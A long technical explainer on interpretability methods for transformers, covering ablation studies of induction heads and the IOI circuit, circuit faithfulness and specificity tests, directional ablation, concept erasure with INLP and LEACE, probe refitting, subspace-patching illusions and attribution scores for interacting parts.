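Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the first large ablation studies of this kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the logit of "Dursley".

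This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" now also encodes that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Dursley" and copies it to the output. One ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because a key computed from "Dursley" alone contains no information about the token before it.

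Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out heads that rely only on which words tend to occur together.

The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning in a broad sense, the tendency of models to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. To test whether the heads were responsible, the researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only.

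A head can be zeroed with a full ablation or a pattern-preserving ablation. In a full ablation, all later computation can change in response, including the attention weights of later heads. A pattern-preserving ablation needs two runs. The first saves all attention weights from the intact model, and the second zeroes the head's output but forces every head to use its saved weights. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, and only the content they move from those positions changes.

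The second method has a simple mathematical meaning in a model without MLPs. With its attention weights fixed, a head only takes weighted sums and multiplies by matrices, so it is a linear map on the residual stream. Take a model with one head in each of two layers, write these maps as $H_1$ and $H_2$, and hold the normalisation fixed. The final stream is

$$z = (1 + H_2)(1 + H_1)\,x = x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x .$$

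Zeroing the first head leaves $x + H_2x$. This subtracts $H_1x$ and $H_2H_1x$, the two terms that contain the first head. Because the unembedding is also linear, their contributions are subtracted from the logits too. In a full ablation, $H_2$ would also change, since the second head's attention weights depend on the first head's output.

This rule fails for MLPs because they are nonlinear. For example, an MLP might add the signals from two heads but never output more than 1. If each head sends 1, the output is 1. Zeroing either head alone leaves the output at 1, and zeroing both brings it to 0, so the output has no separate term for each head that could be subtracted. Olsson and colleagues add that removing a head can shift the usual input of an MLP's neurons enough to disable them, even if the head had no meaningful role in what they compute.

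Freezing the attention weights also hides any contribution a head makes by changing where another head attends. A previous-token head, for example, supports induction mainly by changing the induction head's keys, which affect only where that head attends. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves this contribution in place, so it shows an effect for the induction head, which copies the word, but little or none for the previous-token head, which makes the match possible. Full ablation, or ablation of the edge into the induction head's keys, would reveal the previous-token head's contribution.

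In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads seemed to increase it, partly because the score measures the gap between early and late tokens. Some words are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from repetition in the text. When an ablation damages that knowledge, more of the model's remaining correct predictions come from repetition, and the gap widens.

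For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as clear evidence that induction heads contribute, but only suggestive evidence that they are the main mechanism. One induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much compute to test.

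These ablations show that the heads matter, but they don't test whether the two-head account fully describes how the heads work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account in a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. They kept the connections into the induction heads that the account requires and fed all the others unrelated text. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% means doing no better than a theory in which the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% means matching the original loss on every token.

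Part of the gap arose because several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads had apparently learned to use. Including these routes raised the score to 48.6%. The simplest description of induction heads, the best-known mechanism in transformers, still left out about half of what they did, although the measure is strict. It counts the absolute error on each token, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

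### The circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, sometimes with the connections between them, that a researcher identifies as responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard example is the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the IOI task. It consists of 26 heads, each active only at certain positions, which together make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

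Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. In each prompt, the name that occurs twice is the wrong answer. Three heads near the end of the network had the largest positive direct effect on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers because they attend to a name and copy it. They then searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. In a third search, they found the heads that detect the repetition, including induction heads. The output of the induction heads here mainly indicates where the repeated name first appeared, and doesn't predict the next word.

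Researchers test a proposed circuit with three kinds of ablation.

| Test | What they ablate | Task they measure | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit's own | Performance survives |
| Necessity | The circuit | The circuit's own | Performance falls more than after removing a random set of the same size |
| Specificity | The circuit | Unrelated tasks | Performance falls less than on the circuit's own task |

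To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences of the same form that mention three different names. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the useful information that one name occurs twice. They left all the MLPs intact. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

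Sufficiency turned out to be easy to achieve. A cruder circuit, with fewer heads, came within about 0.1. The difference appeared when Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the circuits. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $F$ the logit difference, then for any set of heads $K$ inside the circuit,

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. They call this completeness. When they removed all three name movers from the full model, its logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit that omits the backups would fail badly after the same removal. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads, while the crude one did not. But a search for the worst possible $K$ found sets for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit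 is therefore incomplete in some way that its discoverers could not identify.

The 87% sufficiency score also depends on how the test is run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the replacement value they used, which positions they ablated, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the remaining heads could still exchange information along connections outside the circuit.

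Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score was very sensitive to such choices. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, because a circuit does not have to compute information that the replacement values already supply, such as the fact that a name comes next.

### Testing circuits on other tasks

Wang and colleagues' criteria all concern performance on IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also tests circuits on unrelated tasks and checks whether they are consistent, meaning that the same units matter from one example to the next. It covers five models: Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which consists of school science questions.

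The researchers built circuits automatically. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with one of two gradient-based approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the units that made the cut in at least half the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLPs as the units, of which the models have between 234 and 1,188, and once with individual MLP neurons, of which there are between 229,376 and 350,208. They then ablated each circuit on 200 new examples of every task and computed three figures:

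- *Reuse* is the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the accuracy after ablating a random control set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average loss when the circuits of the other five tasks are.

The table gives median reuse, and averages over models and tasks for the other two measures.

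| Units and scoring method | Reuse | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. Ablating a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks, but very few of the neurons that mattered in one example mattered in most of the others.

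The main experiments used zero ablation. A check with mean ablation gave the same overall result, and neuron circuits looked somewhat more specific. Accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and at least 0.80 for neurons, so the low specificity of the larger units is not an artefact of zeroing.

Shared MLPs probably explain much of it. MLPs make up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, but 14 of the 17 components common to all six of its EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. The other three were heads that seem to do general work, including one that mostly attends to the start-of-text token. The model's addition circuit contained all 28 MLPs, and removing them all would impair almost any task.

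This also weakens the necessity figure of 0.56. The random control is supposed to contain as many heads and MLPs as the circuit but none of the same ones, which is impossible when the circuit includes most or all of the MLPs. Some of the apparent necessity may simply be the effect of removing MLPs. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because each one is a small fraction of the available neurons.

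Removing components that belonged to only one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, because removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

The choice of scoring method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

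The researchers also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. These behaved much like neuron circuits but were about a tenth of the size. The specificity gap was similar, and average reuse was somewhat higher (17.3%, compared with 9.4%). In IOI, which illustrates low reuse, ablating the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating the top features of each individual example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The common features apparently represent the sentence template, while those that pick out the name vary with the name.

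### What a circuit claim can still support

Passing the necessity test shows only that, on these prompts and with this replacement value, removing the circuit's units harms the task more than removing a comparable random set. The claim should include these conditions, as well as the size of the units and the method that selected them, because changing any of these can change the circuit or its score. The test doesn't show that the circuit is the model's "addition module", or that editing it would leave other abilities unaffected. Two tasks that share a circuit also don't necessarily share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also served a task about coloured objects, but some of that overlap could come from heads that every task needs.

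The results do less to undermine claims about what particular heads do. The automatic circuits are lists of high-scoring units, dominated in some models by MLPs, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit contains only heads at particular positions. They also tested separately what several classes of head do. For the name movers, for example, the name they attended to was among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

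Wang and colleagues also tested their account on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that repeated the other name raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that used the already repeated name again gave 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit. But the experiment tests the proposed mechanism on an intact model, so the result does not depend on a replacement value or the choice of control set.

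## Removing a direction from the residual stream

A single head can write several kinds of information, and several components can write the same kind. If that information lies along one direction of the residual stream, a researcher can remove it whichever components wrote it, and leave the rest of the vector alone. For an activation $h$ and a vector $u$ of length 1, directional ablation computes

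$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u.$$

The edit sets $h\cdot u$, the coordinate of $h$ along $u$, to zero. To remove $k$ directions at once, the researcher uses $k$ perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$ and computes $h' = h - UU^\top h$.

Directional ablation is zero ablation of a single coordinate, $h\cdot u$, so it removes the coordinate's average as well as its variation. Mean ablation of the same coordinate subtracts only its deviation from the average $c$, giving $h' = h - (h\cdot u - c)\,u$.

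The edit applies at one layer, so later components can write along $u$ again. Repeating it at every layer prevents this, but it also removes anything else the model uses that direction for.

### Projection shortens the vector

If $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|h'\| = \|h\|\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}.$$

The shortening enlarges the remaining components after normalisation, which a transformer applies to the stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. For example, ablating $u = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$ and reduces the length from 5 to 4. Normalisation scales the original and ablated vectors to the same length, so the second coordinate ends up 25% larger than it would have been without the ablation.

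Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out the exact effect on the logits when the ablation comes after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. Write $\ell(h)$ for the logits, $d$ for the length of the stream and $f_u$ for the logits that $u$ produces when multiplied by the learned rescaling and the unembedding. Then

$$\ell(h') = \tau\,\big[\,\ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\;\kappa\, f_u\,\big], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}.$$

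The expression in brackets is the intended removal. The factor $\tau$ multiplies every logit, including those of tokens that $u$ does not affect. With $\kappa = 0.6$, $\tau$ is 1.25, so a gap of 2 logits between two such tokens grows to 2.5. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the gap grows by only 0.5%. Because $\tau$ is positive, it cannot change which token ranks first, but it changes probabilities, loss and KL divergence.

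The side effect is harder to calculate at earlier layers. The enlarged coordinates pass through softmax and the MLPs, which are nonlinear, and later components add their outputs to a shorter stream, so those outputs carry more weight. Ablating a random direction does not control for this side effect. The squared cosine between a random direction and a given vector averages $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions, so when $d = 768$, removing the random direction typically shortens the vector by less than 0.1%.

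### Choosing the direction

There are three common ways to choose $u$:

- The difference in means is the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it, scaled to length 1.
- Probe weights come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from $h$.
- Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They need no labels, but a direction can vary a lot without having anything to do with the behaviour in question.

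All three describe how activations vary across prompts. Guo and colleagues proved that this variation does not determine how the rest of the network responds to an edit. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how strongly each feature's activity was associated with the answer. Zeroing the top feature barely changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though that edit was only a quarter as large.

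They chose that example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four models. Estimates based on the network's gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for estimates based on probe weights. For instance, a probe fitted at the last position predicts no effect from a feature that is active only at earlier positions.

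*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a further weakness of probe weights. Researchers usually train a probe on standardised activations, in which every coordinate has the same spread. To convert the weights back, they divide each one by its coordinate's standard deviation, which inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary. The model may barely use the resulting direction. In one of Jiang's models, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the lack of damage from ablating it was uninformative.

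### Removing a property instead of an axis

Amnesic probing tries to remove everything a linear classifier could use to recover a property, and then checks whether the model still does its job. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's final activations, from which the model predicts words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

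1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project out the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

INLP can remove hundreds of directions, and removing that many would harm a model whatever they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the correct labels for the property back to the model, retrained its output layer, and checked whether performance recovered. If it didn't, INLP must have removed more than the property.

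BERT correctly predicted a word 94% of the time when that word was visible in the input. Removing the distinction between broad word classes, such as nouns and verbs, lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy at 94%, although a probe could identify those points 85% of the time. A probe can therefore easily read a property from the activations even when the output layer doesn't use it.

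In a second version, which hid the word, accuracy fell mainly on function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments with INLP and two methods that remove fewer directions, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE refines this idea. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model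 scored 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed word class (45) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad word class (12) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so we can't infer anything about grammar from its large effects. It had made 779 projections to remove grammatical role from activations with only 768 dimensions. Mean projection removed 41 directions and LEACE at most 41, and both did more damage than their random controls on every property. BERT seems to use grammatical role to predict words, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 7 to 15 points, rather than the 87 suggested by the original INLP experiment.

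### How LEACE works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, aims at a condition called linear guardedness. Under this condition, no linear predictor of the property achieves a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation altogether. For a property with two classes, this amounts to both classes having the same average activation. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives it, the edit is

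$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations. The matrix $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the property, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling.

With two classes, $P$ picks out a single direction. If $c$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

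$$h' = h - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c.$$

Ordinary directional ablation along $c$ subtracts $\frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c$ from the activation $h$. LEACE also moves $h$ only along $c$, and both edits make the class averages equal, but they subtract different amounts of $c$. LEACE gives less weight to noisy coordinates when it computes this amount, which makes the average squared change the smallest possible for an affine edit that equalises the class averages.

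When the researcher knows each example's label $Z$, the edit can be smaller still. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the nearest activation with no linear relation to the label is

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]),$$

which subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label would predict. With two classes, this shifts each class by a constant until their averages coincide and preserves all the variation within each class.

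None of these edits removes information that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose a property is present when $h$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and absent when $h$ is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, with all four equally likely. Both classes average $(0,0)$, so LEACE changes nothing. An MLP could still recover the property perfectly by checking whether the two signs match.

### Refitting the probe after the ablation

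Many studies remove only the single direction that a probe has found for a property. They conclude that the model needs the property if performance collapses and doesn't need it otherwise. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the property. Jiang checked this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

The experiments used small four-layer networks with a 128-dimensional stream, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. Each network had to track a running state:

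- whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even (parity)
- how three objects are arranged after a series of rearrangements
- how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets

The new probes recovered the original accuracy. In the first layer of the transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In the last layer of a Mamba model trained on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing one direction changed accuracy by at most 0.02 in 58 of 60 runs. New probes also recovered the accuracy when Jiang removed all the directions the original probe used, of which there are $K-1$ for a property with $K$ classes.

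This can happen if, for example, the activation stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available, and doesn't change if they use the second, even though the model depends on $y$. The bracket transformer resembled the first case, since it lost almost a third of its accuracy while the refitted probe lost none.

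The example also shows that the choice of direction matters. The difference in means for $h = (y, y)$ points along $(1, 1)$, so removing it erases both copies. For any two-class property, removing the difference in means makes the class averages equal, so a refitted linear probe should gain little or nothing over guessing. Jiang's refits are therefore strong evidence against ablating a probe's direction but much weaker evidence against ablating the difference in means. In either case, the check requires fitting only one more probe.

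### Testing necessity with a whole subspace

Jiang then deleted the subspace that INLP finds, rather than a single direction, while the model ran, and compared the effect with that of deleting random subspaces of the same size. Jiang measured the effect as relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the intact model's advantage over chance. The table gives averages over four training runs and includes two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M.

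| Model and task | Directions removed | New probe (chance) | Relative loss | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, arrangement | 96 of 128 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
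| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 of 768 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Removing one direction reduced the small models' performance on parity and arrangement by at most 4.9%, which suggested that they didn't use what the probe had found. Removing the subspace reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. The contrast may be smaller, though, because an appendix gives 32% for removing one direction from the parity transformer.

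The bracket results are harder to interpret because removing a random subspace of that size is also destructive. The separation was much clearer when Jiang removed only 32 directions from the small transformer, which gave a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

The random subspaces show that removing just any set of that many directions would not do the same damage, but they don't show that the removed directions contained only parity. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP removes much more than its target. Because parity has only two values, LEACE would need to remove only one direction, whereas INLP removed 140 on average from Pythia. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would show how much of the 0.71 is due to parity itself.

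Erasure in the pretrained models was also incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds, but removing other information would inflate them. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Even complete linear erasure doesn't show whether the model needs the property. In one run of the small Mamba model, INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, near chance, but the model itself lost no accuracy. The model may have kept parity in a nonlinear form. Jiang points to an earlier attempt at nonlinear erasure that blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier but failed to stop another, so nonlinear erasure remains unsolved.

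### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Researchers often intervene at the layer where a probe is most accurate, but in Jiang's pretrained models, ablation reduced performance on the bracket task more at a different layer. Counting layers from 0, the probe for nesting depth was most accurate in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, its last layer. Ablating the probe's direction there reduced performance by 19%, compared with 30% in layer 7. In Pythia-410M, the probe was most accurate in layer 22 of 24, where ablation reduced performance by 4%, compared with 21% in layer 9.

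This sweep removed one direction per layer, so it measures how sensitive each layer is to that edit, not where the model needs nesting depth. The standard deviations (19 points for the peak in the smaller Pythia and 23 in the larger) are also about as large as the differences. On parity and arrangement, Pythia-160M's two peaks fell in the same layer, but the losses were below 4%.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch using INLP, which makes the earlier finding more credible. Removing information about broad word class hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words most around layer 3 and in layer 12, though probes could identify the class accurately only near the end of the network.

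Later layers can also recover a property after INLP removes it, because INLP leaves nonlinear traces that those layers can turn back into a linear form. With the word unmasked, Elazar and colleagues removed broad word class from one of BERT's layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes scored 6 to 13 points below normal when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below when it was in the second half of the network. A small drop in performance after early erasure therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the property.

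Comparisons between layers also require the probe and the ablation to use the same vector. In the software Jiang used for Pythia, the last saved activation is taken after the final normalisation, but ablating the last layer edits the stream before that normalisation. A researcher who trains the probe on the saved activation and ablates the layer's output is therefore working with two different vectors, and the code gives no warning.

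### Controls for a position subspace

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small represents position and includes an instructive set of controls. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The study found five heads in two early layers that write the token's position into the residual stream a second time, mostly in new directions. At most 19% of the variance in any head's positional output lay in the subspace that contained nearly all of the original position code.

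To test whether later layers use this second code, they found 20 directions that captured 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined positional output. They projected these directions out of those heads' outputs only, which left the original code intact, and measured the next-token loss.

| Ablation | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Position subspace, from the five position heads | 0.0117 |
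| Same subspace, from early heads that do not write this code | 0.0003 |
| Random subspace of 20 dimensions | 0.0011 |

The second row shows that removing these directions from arbitrarily chosen heads does no harm, and the third shows that the damage isn't a general effect of removing 20 dimensions. The main effect is small, equivalent to a perplexity increase of about 1.2%, and would be hard to distinguish from general disruption without the controls.

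The effect also varied by token type as one would expect if the model uses position to follow sequences. Loss rose by 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers and 0.016 on tokens that begin a word, but only 0.002 on punctuation, and it fell slightly on tokens that continue a word. Among later heads, the ablation changed attention most in layer 2 and progressively less in deeper layers.

These controls match the number of dimensions but not the amount of activity removed. According to Adler and colleagues, position explains 90% to 99% of the variation in each head's output for a given token. The chosen subspace therefore contains most of the variation in these heads' output, while 20 random directions out of 768 would contain about 3% on average. For single directions, Jiang used a stricter control, drawing random directions whose projections varied as much as the probe's, to within 20%. Ablating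 these never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4% in relative terms. This control still matches only the variance, so it can fail to account for the shortening caused by removing a large constant component along $u$.

### When a direction works through a dormant pathway

Jiang's refits show that an ablation can leave in place the information it was supposed to remove. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error, in which an intervention changes the output as expected although the model does not normally use the chosen direction. They study subspace patching, which gives an activation $h_B$ the coordinate that another prompt's activation $h_A$ has along $v$:

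$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot v - h_B\cdot v)\,v.$$

Their smallest example is a network with a single input $x$, three hidden units $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals $x$, and the third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs.

Now let $v$ point halfway between the first two units, along $(1, 1, 0)$. If the input is 1 and the researcher patches from an input of 3, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output becomes $2\cdot 1 + 1 = 3$. This matches the output for an input of 3, so $v$ appears to carry the signal. But the third unit, which actually carries it, still holds 1. The patch changed the output by using the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

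Directional ablation along the same $v$ is just as misleading. It turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0. The ablation has only added an equal and opposite signal, but a researcher would conclude that it had deleted the original. Refitting a probe would expose the mistake, because the third unit still holds the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to later heads about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used gradient descent to find a direction in its hidden activations that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 47% on average.

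Two checks revealed the problem. First, patching the whole MLP increased the logit difference by 8%, which should not happen if part of the MLP carries the signal. Second, an MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on its output. After the part of the direction in those dimensions was removed, patching along the remainder reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. If the direction had carried the signal, removing that part would not have weakened its effect.

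They also found a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, and this direction passed the corresponding test. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 141%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. When they removed the part of the direction that later components could not use, patching still reduced the logit difference by 128%. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP.

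Another reading of such cases is that the MLP may contain two sets of directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other, so that patching one of them reveals a real signal. In the three-unit network, the two readings are equally valid, because rotating the hidden units can turn the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues consider this reading unlikely for GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Their results also suggest that, for this reading to hold, almost every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a cancelling pair.

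## Dividing credit among parts whose effects interact

The effects of ablating parts one at a time add up to the effect of ablating them together only if the parts do not interact. In transformers they often do, as when several passages repeat the same fact or attention heads can replace one another. Several methods exist for dividing the credit for an answer among such parts, and they can give very different results for the same model and prompt.

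### Two passages with the same fact

Take again the question of when a bridge opened, with two passages in the prompt that both give the year. Let $v_1$ be 1 if the first passage is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and define $v_2$ in the same way for the second. If either passage is enough for the right answer, the model's success is

$$f(v_1,v_2) = 1-(1-v_1)(1-v_2),$$

which is 0 only when both passages are missing. Four common scores for the first passage are:

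- The leave-one-out effect is $f(1,1)-f(0,1) = 1-1 = 0$.
- The gradient treats $v_1$ as a continuous quantity and asks how fast $f$ changes with it. The derivative is $1-v_2$, which is 0 at the full prompt.
- The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, adds the passages one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The first passage contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is ½.
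- Integrated gradients fade both passages in together, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and average the gradient along the way: $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = ½$.

The second passage gets the same scores by symmetry. Now suppose the model needs both passages, because one names the bridge and the other gives the year for that name. Then $f = v_1v_2$, and the scores are as follows.

| Score for each passage | Either is enough | Model needs both | Question it helps answer |
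|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | What changes if I delete only this passage? |
| Gradient at the full prompt | 0 | 1 | What changes if I weaken this passage slightly? |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | What does this passage add, averaged over all orders? |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | What does it add as all passages fade in together? |

Leave-one-out scores sum to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, although the two passages together raise $f$ by exactly 1 in both. Shapley values always sum to the total change, a property called completeness. But each passage's Shapley value is ½ in both cases, so the scores do not show whether deleting one passage would change the answer. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that any method whose scores are complete and linear (the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores) can do no better than random guessing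 at predicting how a model responds to local changes, a result that *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher also has to delete both passages together and compute the interaction, $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$. It is −1 when either passage alone is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

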